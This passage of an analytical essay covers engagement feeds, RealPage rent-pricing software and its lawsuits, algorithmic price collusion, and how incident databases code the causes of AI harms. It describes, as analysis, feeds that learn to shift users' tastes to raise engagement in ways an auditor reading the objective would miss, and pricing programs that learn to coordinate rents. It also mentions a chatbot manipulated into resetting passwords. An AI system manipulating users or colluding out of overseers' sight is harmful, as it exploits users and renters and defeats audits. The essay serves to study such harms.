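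The system doesn't need a model of users' tastes. Critch and Russell point out that even "model-free" methods, which learn what works without modeling the world, can control things they can't observe directly. The feed might learn only that angry videos shown to a certain kind of user are followed by high engagement totals.

Critch and Russell call it "racketeering" when a system creates problems that make its users rely on it more, as X-corp's testing system did. A system can do this by raising other people's expectations of a user. Human designers can build in this effect without machine learning. According to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, the plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case complained about Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages on Snapchat. A teenager who takes a day off also breaks a friend's streak. A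 feed trained on engagement could in principle find similar tricks that nobody designed.

The best argument that such a feed is still non-agentic is that it can do very little. It can affect the world only by ordering posts, the company sets its objective, and it may contain nothing that resembles a plan. Learning to show angry videos to certain people is very different from deciding to make them angry.

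A feed can still count as an agent even though its owner sets its objective and it can take only a few actions. Hendrycks and colleagues count a program that trades shares as an agent, and its owner sets its objective too. A small set of actions makes a system narrow, which is a separate matter from agency. A feed trained to shift tastes scores high on all four properties that Chan and colleagues use: nobody tells it how to reach its goal, no human checks its choices, it maximizes a number, and its choices today depend on what they will make possible next month.

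Christiano's comparison with a toaster also suggests testing whether improving a feed would make it better at causing the effect in question. A better version of the feed in the example would be better at changing the user's tastes, because that is how it gets its reward, so it seems right to call it a very narrow agent. Pinterest's ranking, which scores images partly by signs that a user will return, is closer to the boundary. It would count as an agent if training favored images because they turned people into users who return, and not just because they appealed to people who were going to return anyway.

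The experiments on X did not test for this. A ranking that only predicts clicks could also shift political opinions, because some accounts attract more clicks and users then follow those accounts.

Agency doesn't affect how a feed is classified on the accountability tree, but it does in the four-source scheme. A feed with an incentive to change people is a much better example of a rogue AI than one with badly chosen weights, and making it more capable would make the problem worse. Changing a weight might not fix it, because the incentive comes from optimizing over a long horizon.

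An auditor couldn't rule this out just by reading the feed's stated objective. If a company keeps whichever version of its feed retains the most users over several months, selection alone could produce such a feed, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The auditor would have to check how long the tests run, what they reward, and whether the winning versions change users' tastes.

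## Software that sets rents

The worry about rent-setting software is that landlords who should be competing with each other have stopped. RealPage, a Texas company, sells the leading programs of this kind in the United States. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that landlords use them for about 4.2 million apartments. That is about a tenth of all rentals in metropolitan areas, and over 30% of those in buildings with 20 or more units.

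### From a signed lease to a recommended rent

Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a civil complaint whose claims against RealPage never reached a trial. It describes how landlords who use the two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, send RealPage nightly data on each apartment, including the rent after discounts, lease length and layout. RealPage also gets confidential data from landlords who license its other products, covering more than 16 million units in all, and makes over 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents and vacancies.

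Each night the program forecasts how many apartments a building will have to fill and how many people will apply. It estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, then works out the highest rent that would still fill the target number of apartments. It also tracks nearby competitors' rents and, if they go up, recommends an increase even when the building's own supply and demand are in balance. It can recommend a rent above the competitors' maximum but never one below their minimum.

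In the morning, a property manager can accept all the recommendations at once. To decline one, the manager must give a written business reason to a RealPage adviser, who can take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Landlords can also turn on automatic acceptance, which lets the program change rents without anyone's approval, by default by up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

How often landlords accept the software's recommended rent depends on how acceptance is defined. From January 2017 to June 2023, the final rent for new leases was within 1% of the recommendation 40 to 50% of the time, within 2.5% nearly 60% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. Calder-Wang and Kim repeat a press figure of 80 to 90%, which matches only the loosest of these definitions. Under that definition, a landlord whose recommended rent was $1,500 could charge $75 more or less and still count as having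 accepted it.

Calder-Wang and Kim find it unclear whether the program works from the demand that each landlord faces alone or the demand that all its users face together, so what it maximizes remains unsettled. The combined demand is less sensitive to price, because a renter who leaves one user's building may move into another's.

### Two landlords and one program

Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar apartments on the same street, and each can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month:

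| Rents | Apartments A fills | A's income | Apartments B fills | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 96 | $144,000 | 96 | $144,000 |
| A charges $1,500, B charges $1,600 | 100 | $150,000 | 86 | $137,600 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 92 | $147,200 | 92 | $147,200 |

A and B each earn more by charging $1,500, whatever the other charges, so if they decide separately, both will charge $1,500. A program that maximizes their combined income will recommend $1,600 to both. If both accept, 184 households will pay an extra $100 a month, and eight apartments that would have had tenants will stand empty.

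Either landlord could now gain $2,800 a month by going back to $1,500. That is less than 2% of the building's income, so having to write a justification and argue with an adviser might be enough to deter the landlord. President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers also argues in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that rents can stay above the competitive level when overriding the software is burdensome.

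The program may coordinate rents even without a joint objective. Suppose it is designed to maximize each landlord's own income, but learns from months in which both landlords raised rents. In those months, a $100 increase emptied four apartments in each building. If only one landlord had raised the rent, ten apartments in that building would have emptied. The program uses the smaller number, so it recommends the increase to both landlords, and the next month's data seem to confirm its estimate. An auditor who read the program's objective would find nothing about cooperation.

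### What renters may have overpaid

Calder-Wang and Kim combined records of which management companies had adopted pricing software with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They wanted to find out whether the software helped landlords respond faster to the market, coordinate with each other, or both.

They found strong evidence that buildings with the software responded faster to changes in the market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, these buildings charged less and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. So the software seems to have been good for renters, at least during the recession.

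The evidence of coordination is less direct. Users of a program charged higher rents and had more vacancies in neighborhoods where more buildings used it. Faster responses alone shouldn't produce that combination, though changes in landlords' costs might. So the researchers modeled how renters choose apartments in ten cities and tested which kind of landlord behavior fit the rents better. For the period before RealPage bought its main competitor in December 2017, the test favored joint profit maximization among users of the same program, but not between users of different programs. The result for the merged company was inconclusive.

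Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent of an affected apartment in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, this comes to $1.26 billion a year, although they report a total of about $1.5 billion. They stress that they did not detect any act of coordination and did not assess whether the pricing was legal.

The White House economists estimated a much higher figure, $70 a month or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. They calculated the markup that landlords would charge if they coordinated and subtracted the markup they would charge if they acted independently. They consider the total a lower bound because it leaves out landlords who don't use the software but raise their rents when competitors do.

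The White House estimate does not independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's findings, because the White House economists assumed that coordination was taking place and, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), took their measures of renters' sensitivity to price from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. A RealPage spokeswoman told Axios (*Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says*, 2024) that the report was "riddled with flawed assumptions", above all the assumption that all property managers set coordinated rents. That is a fair objection to the White House estimate but a weaker one to Calder-Wang and Kim, who tested for coordination.

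Other economists question how much landlords could gain by coordinating. In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that fixed capacity shrinks the gain. One possible reason, shown in the table, is that the cheaper landlord runs out of apartments and can't take any more of the other's renters. The three economists also point out that a landlord may leave an apartment empty in the hope of a better rent later, so vacancies alongside high rents don't prove collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the effect of shared information from that of collusion in a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

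### Lawsuits, settlements and bans

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. The Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The amended complaint, which ten states joined, accuses RealPage and the landlords of unlawfully agreeing to share sensitive data and to use the software to align rents. It also accuses RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, where the company estimated its share at 80% or more. The complaint quotes a landlord as saying of another RealPage product that uses subscribers' data, "That's classic price fixing".

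RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- With narrow exceptions, the program can't use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on nonpublic data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and must set their own limits for automatic acceptance.
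- Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

RealPage settled without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

These terms would stop the program from passing one landlord's current rents to another. They may do less about a program that has learned from months when rents rose together, because year-old leases and a building's own records contain the same pattern.

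Several landlords have settled too. In March 2026, a judge approved the federal deal with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In the renters' case, a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for people who rented from October 2018 to November 2025 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). If the overcharge was $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments throughout that period, the settlements would repay about 4% of the total overcharge.

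A group of states argues that the federal deal doesn't end their claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia was due to take RealPage and several landlords to trial in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has canceled that date.

Some governments have written new rules instead of relying on antitrust law. *Data debate* (Boisseau, 2025) describes a growing wave of state and local regulation. San Francisco bans any use of algorithms in setting rents, according to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025). A ban that broad would prevent coordination through software, but it would also lose the faster rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found in the recession.

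### High prices without a shared vendor

Prices may rise even when sellers don't share a program. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which each firm's program learned what to charge by trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

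*Artificial Collusion* disputes how much this matters in practice, finding that such programs learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can persist without punishment, so a regulator who looks for punishment could miss them.

The best-known field evidence comes from German gas stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It is less clear how it did so, and the stations may have been using related programs.

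### Too little competition

In the four-source scheme, the AI race category covers harm from excessive competition, but rents rose here because landlords competed too little. Competition may still help explain why the software spread. One landlord said it "gives me chills" to imagine not having YieldStar while others were using it. But a rush to buy software that priced each building independently wouldn't have caused this harm.

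The other sources of risk fit no better. The purpose was profit, not the devastation that malicious use involves. Organizational risks are about accidents, but software that raises rents is doing what its customers pay for. It isn't proxy gaming either, because the program's measure of success, revenue, is close to what landlords want. A better measure of landlords' interests would not help renters, who want something else.

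The scheme arguably has no reason to include an overcharge of $25 a month, because it is not a catastrophe. But even a catastrophic version of this harm would have no obvious place among the four sources. For example, the sellers of grain or insulin could coordinate in the same way and price millions of people out of the market.

Some remedies for AI race would help, such as regulation that binds every firm and documentation of training data. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend cooperation between countries in a race, and cooperation between rivals is what the landlords are accused of.

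### The vendor, the landlords and independent programs

RealPage is a unified creator on the accountability tree, and it told customers that "a rising tide raises all ships", so it presumably expected to affect whole markets. RealPage (2024) said that its software makes rental housing healthier and more efficient. If the company believed this, the harm is Type 3 (worse than expected). If it foresaw the overcharge and went ahead, Type 4 (willful indifference) seems to fit best.

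However, Type 4 is meant for side effects. A factory owner would be just as happy if the smoke hurt nobody, but a landlord can't profit from an overcharge unless a renter pays it. Anyone who knowingly aimed for that profit arguably intended the harm, which would make it Type 5, criminal weaponization, a strange label for a civil dispute about rents. The remedy for Type 4, regular outside examination, fits much better and resembles the monitor in the settlement.

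The landlords are mainly users, and the tree has no separate place for users. But according to the complaint, several of the largest landlords tested AI Revenue Management before its release and gave feedback on it. Landlords also supply the data. If they count as creators, the tree's first question is whether RealPage and its customers form a unified group. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) reads the complaint as describing RealPage as "an algorithmic cartel manager", and a cartel is fairly unified. If each landlord just bought a useful product, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. The classification therefore depends on whether there was an agreement, which was the issue in the lawsuits and was left undecided by the settlements.

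Programs that separately learn to charge high prices are a much clearer case of Type 1. Collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement, as *Learning to Charge More* explains, so antitrust law may not apply to these programs. The Type 1 remedy, a regulator who can watch many firms at once, would at least make someone responsible for detecting this pricing. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* develops one possible tool, an audit that tests a seller's pricing data for signs of collusion.

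### Whether a steady overcharge accumulates

On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the overcharge matters if it leaves society less able to cope with later shocks. A constant overcharge can do this to a household. Suppose a family could save $60 a month at the competitive rent, or $2,160 over three years. An overcharge of $25 a month would reduce those savings to $1,260, and one of $70 would leave the family $360 in debt. The family would then be more likely to lose its home if someone lost a job. According to the complaint, 12.1 million American households were already spending more than half their income on rent in 2022.

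Showing that society as a whole gets weaker is harder. The money goes to landlords, who may save or invest it, and higher rents give developers a reason to build where land and local rules allow. The overcharge is also limited, because even perfectly coordinated landlords stop raising rents once the extra vacancies would cost them more than the higher rents bring in. Researchers could look for accumulation by checking whether renters have more trouble recovering from the same wave of layoffs in neighborhoods where many landlords use the software than in similar neighborhoods where few do.

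## How researchers code the causes of catalogued risks and reported incidents

Classifying the rent software on the accountability tree would require facts about agreements and expectations that years of lawsuits have not established. Researchers who catalogue thousands of AI harms can't investigate each one that closely, so they write coding rules, apply them to every entry and count the results. For a narrow tool, these rules largely determine whether researchers record the software or a person as the cause.

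### The AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain, listed 1,725 risks from 74 documents in March 2026. The researchers wanted a common vocabulary because writers on AI often use one word for several risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. This confusion adds to what Kasirzadeh calls the risk fragmentation problem.

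In April 2024 the researchers searched for documents that classify AI risks. The search, reference lists and early suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. A program trained on two reviewers' decisions moved the most promising records to the front of the queue. The reviewers stopped after reading 7,945 titles and abstracts, and 43 documents qualified. One paper that the researchers already knew should be included was several thousand places down the queue, and they found it only after switching to a different program. Experts later recommended 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified.

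For each risk, a coder answers three questions:

- Entity: does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by something else?
- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear and mixed cases. Coders follow the wording of the source document and try not to infer what its authors meant. They were able to code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks.

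The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, uses the same three questions. A program coded its incidents, 988 in all. The percentages for incidents below are calculated from its counts:

| | Catalogued risks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 42% | 71% |
| Entity: human | 38% | 28% |
| Entity: other | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
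| Intent: other | 30% | 1% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Timing: other | 25% | 1% |

The first column reflects how people write about risk, so its 42% figure does not mean that AI causes 42% of the danger. A risk that ten documents mention can count ten times, and the repository has no information on how likely or severe any risk is.

In some categories the source documents mostly agree about who causes the harm. They attribute 87% of the risks from false or misleading information to AI, and 81% of those from fraud and scams to humans. The researchers single out four categories where the documents agree much less:

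| Category | AI | Human | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised privacy | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Governance failure | 17% | 55% | 28% |

The list could also include inequality and worse jobs, which is coded 46% human and 33% AI, a closer split than for privacy. People who lose their jobs to software can reasonably blame either the software or the employer who bought it.

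### Who acts when a tool does harm

The hospital cost predictor shows how hard the entity question is to answer for a narrow tool. Its manufacturer chose to predict cost, hospitals set the cutoffs, and doctors largely followed the scores, while the software only produced a number. A coder can answer "AI", which treats the software as if it had decided to pass over sicker patients, or can name one of the humans.

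The source's wording usually determines which cause a coder records. Under the repository's definitions, "choosing poor training data" is a human cause. The same notes give "an AI system inadvertently developing biases due to incomplete training data" as an example of an unintentional risk, and a coder who follows that wording would presumably answer "AI", although the defect is the same and only the subject of the sentence has changed. In the documents, 71% of the risks of unfair discrimination are attributed to AI and 13% to humans, even though the repository's summary of the topic begins with people's stereotypes and the choices of the people who build AI.

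The researchers started from Yampolskiy's grid and asked about the "cause" of each risk, but the coders found that this could mean almost anything. They proposed asking about the "actor" instead, which became "entity" in the final version. The new question is easier to apply, but it suits agents better than tools because a coder has to look for somebody or something that acted.

"Other" is the most accurate category for the hospital tool, since it covers harm that people and software cause together. But it also covers documents that don't specify a cause. A reader who sees that 20% of risks are "other" can't tell how many writers thought humans and AI were jointly responsible and how many never considered the question.

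Coders marked 416 incidents as intentional but only 289 as having a human or "other" cause, so they must have coded at least 127 incidents as both intentional and caused by AI. Some of these may involve systems that did pursue a goal. But "intentional" only requires an expected outcome from pursuing a goal, and the goal can be a company's. If a company expects its feed to keep teenagers awake, coders could mark that harm as intentional and caused by AI even if the feed has no intentions.

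Coders may also tend to name a human as the cause only when the human is malicious. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and 281 with a human cause. The two groups may not contain the same incidents, but if they mostly do, coders have attributed almost no incidents to careless hospitals or indifferent companies.

This matters when someone uses the codes to choose remedies. *The AI risk repository* suggests that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI actions through technical standards. If a coder had answered "AI" for the hospital tool, a regulator might have asked for more accurate predictions, when the problem was the choice of target. However, the paper also points out that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design or governance.

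When the repository absorbs Critch and Russell's taxonomy, it similarly drops what the creators expected, which is the basis of their accountability tree. It puts their example of addictive products, whose creators misjudged the products' reach, under AI systems that lack capability or robustness, but an addictive product may be very capable. It puts the companies they describe as willfully indifferent under competitive dynamics, although a monopoly can be indifferent too.

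The repository lists the drug-design demonstration under weapons, among the risks from malicious actors. Here it does attribute the outcome to a human choice, stating that a company "used generative AI to develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents". But this wording wrongly suggests that the company made the chemicals, when the output was a list of predictions.

### A study of 1,901 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed set of rules. It examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI later causes. The study combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, then kept the 1,901 involving a company that filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of those 1,901 incidents.

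A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded every incident from the database record and the articles it cited. It had to support each label with an exact quotation. It could code only harm that the sources reported as having happened, including harm alleged in a lawsuit. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The researchers resolved disagreements by hand.

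These rules avoid some of the trouble with a single "entity" by having coders record the provider, which developed the system, separately from the deployer, which used it. There can be several of each. For the hospital tool, coders would enter the manufacturer and the hospital. For the rent software, they would enter RealPage and the landlords who used it. The coding therefore includes users, who have no place on the accountability tree.

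Agreement was good overall. On 100 incidents, the larger model and a human coder reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Between the two models, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. It seems easier to establish who made a system than who was using it when it did harm.

### The first layer of harm

Coders also record where each harm first arose. Leaving out seven incidents whose type of risk the company had stopped disclosing, Allmendinger and colleagues found:

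| Layer | What it covers | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system's own outputs or behavior, such as an error or a biased score | 1,107 | 58% |
| Human interaction | The way people use or meet the system, such as deception or overreliance | 472 | 25% |
| Systemic | Wider systems, such as labor markets, institutions or the environment | 315 | 17% |

Kappa for this label was 0.73 to 0.80. If both models used the three layers in these proportions, they would agree on 43% of incidents by chance, so a kappa in that range would mean they agreed on about 85 to 89% overall.

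Researchers assign each incident to only one layer, the first at which harm occurred. A wrong output that hurts the person it concerns is "capability", and a harm that exists only in aggregate is "systemic". The hospital tool's scores were wrong about individual patients' needs, so the case would be "capability", even if the bias later made whole communities distrust hospitals.

The rule prevents double counting, and coders can apply it without guessing about distant effects. But the 17% is therefore only the share of incidents that began at the systemic layer, and it excludes those that began at another layer and later reached it. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, local harms spread from one part of society to another. Coders would enter most of those harms under capability or human interaction, so a society could move along the pathway while the systemic share stayed the same.

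### Intended use and misuse

Coders also label whether the harm came from a use that the provider intended. They first state the system's purpose as the provider presents it. If the harmful use fits that purpose, they code it as within purpose, even when the harm came from an error, a bias or the design. Otherwise, they code it as misuse and record whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.

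Using a system to cause harm therefore counts as misuse even when the system worked as designed. An attack with the drug-design program would be misuse even if every prediction was accurate, because the label describes the use, and a weapon designer would want the program to work well.

The other half of the rule is less helpful for narrow tools, because the label "within purpose" doesn't separate tools that fail from tools that succeed at something harmful. The rent software, an engagement-based feed and the hospital predictor would all get that label. Yet the hospital tool performed worse than its buyers wanted, while the rent software apparently gave landlords what they paid for at renters' expense. Better testing could help with the hospital tool, but testing whether the rent software raises revenue would only confirm that it works.

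Allmendinger and colleagues don't report the overall split between intended use and misuse. The closest figure is for the risk category "malicious actors and misuse", which makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample. The drop comes from how the sample was selected. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in this category, the sources name no company, so there are no filings to compare. The category also leaves out some misuse. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to reset Instagram passwords. Allmendinger and colleagues classify this incident under security vulnerabilities, though it would be misuse by a third party.

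### Narrow and general-purpose systems

None of these datasets separates narrow tools from general-purpose systems, so they can't show what share of the harm comes from each. Several labels in the 1,901-incident study nearly make this distinction. One describes what the system did, using eight verbs such as "forecast", "compare", "generate" and "act". The hospital tool forecasts and a feed compares, while "act" is for systems that carry out a strategy toward a goal and update it along the way. But coders record what the system did in that incident, and a chatbot can also forecast or compare.

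Another label records who, if anyone, stood between the system's output and the person it harmed. Its levels range from output that takes effect without review to a person acting with the system "as a tool in their hands". The label captures directness of impact, one of the four properties of agency that Chan and colleagues use. A narrow tool can be hard to assign to one level. The hospital selected its highest-scoring patients automatically, with no human in the loop, but left the next group to their doctors. Rent software changes level when a landlord turns on automatic acceptance.

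The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview*, another machine-coded version of the AI Incident Database, sorts incidents by the system's main purpose. The most common purpose is generating deepfake videos. This label covers both programs that only make deepfakes, which are narrow tools, and general-purpose models, which may be able to produce the same videos.

The literature behind the repository leans toward general systems. Of its 74 documents, 35 are about language models, generative AI, general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, and 27 don't define the type of AI. The researchers also excluded documents about a single sector, a single kind of risk or a very specific tool. That was sensible for a general catalogue, but much of what experts know about hospital software or rent-setting is in documents of this kind. The researchers advise people interested in a narrow area,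 such as medical diagnosis, to use specialized taxonomies.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 goes further by covering only general-purpose AI. It has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Like Google DeepMind's four areas, they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, as the report says. The categories would suit narrow tools reasonably well, since the hospital predictor could be a malfunction and the flash crash a systemic risk, but the report's scope excludes both, along with feed rankers and rent software. A government that relied only on this report for guidance on AI risk would therefore miss most of the large-scale harms that narrow tools have already caused.

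### Reporting bias and slow harm

An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Suppose deepfake scams and biased hospital scores each harm 1,000 people in a year, and the news covers 200 of the scam cases and 10 of the hospital cases. Scams would make up about 95% of the recorded incidents. This invented example may exaggerate the gap, but its direction is plausible, because a scam victim usually finds out and can show the video to a reporter, while a patient whose score was too low probably never learns that the score existed.

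The mix of reports can also change quickly. In an earlier set of figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported for 2025. The higher share for 2025 may reflect more fraud, more attention to it, or both. Allmendinger and colleagues add that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

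In the 1,901-incident study, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They never disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after, for 98% of the harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power, compared with 33% of system failures. The researchers suggest that companies tell investors about a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it, and that harm spread across the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim.

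Even with perfect reporting, the number of incidents would not measure the amount of harm. The study counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. A car crash that injures one person therefore counts the same as a biased tool that scores patients all over the country.

Harm that builds up slowly is the hardest to count. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when a database dated it, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days. These figures cover only harms that somebody eventually traced to a beginning. An extra $25 a month in rent, for example, has no obvious start date, and a renter can't detect it by looking at a lease.

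The study also excludes news reports of hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, so it would exclude a report of the drug-design demonstration. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that "could have caused harm" in its definition of an incident, but its framework is for general-purpose AI.

Researchers found the hospital tool's bias and the evidence of higher rents by analyzing large sets of records. Individual complaints probably wouldn't have revealed either pattern. An incident database can add an entry once such a study is published, but someone has to look for the harm first.
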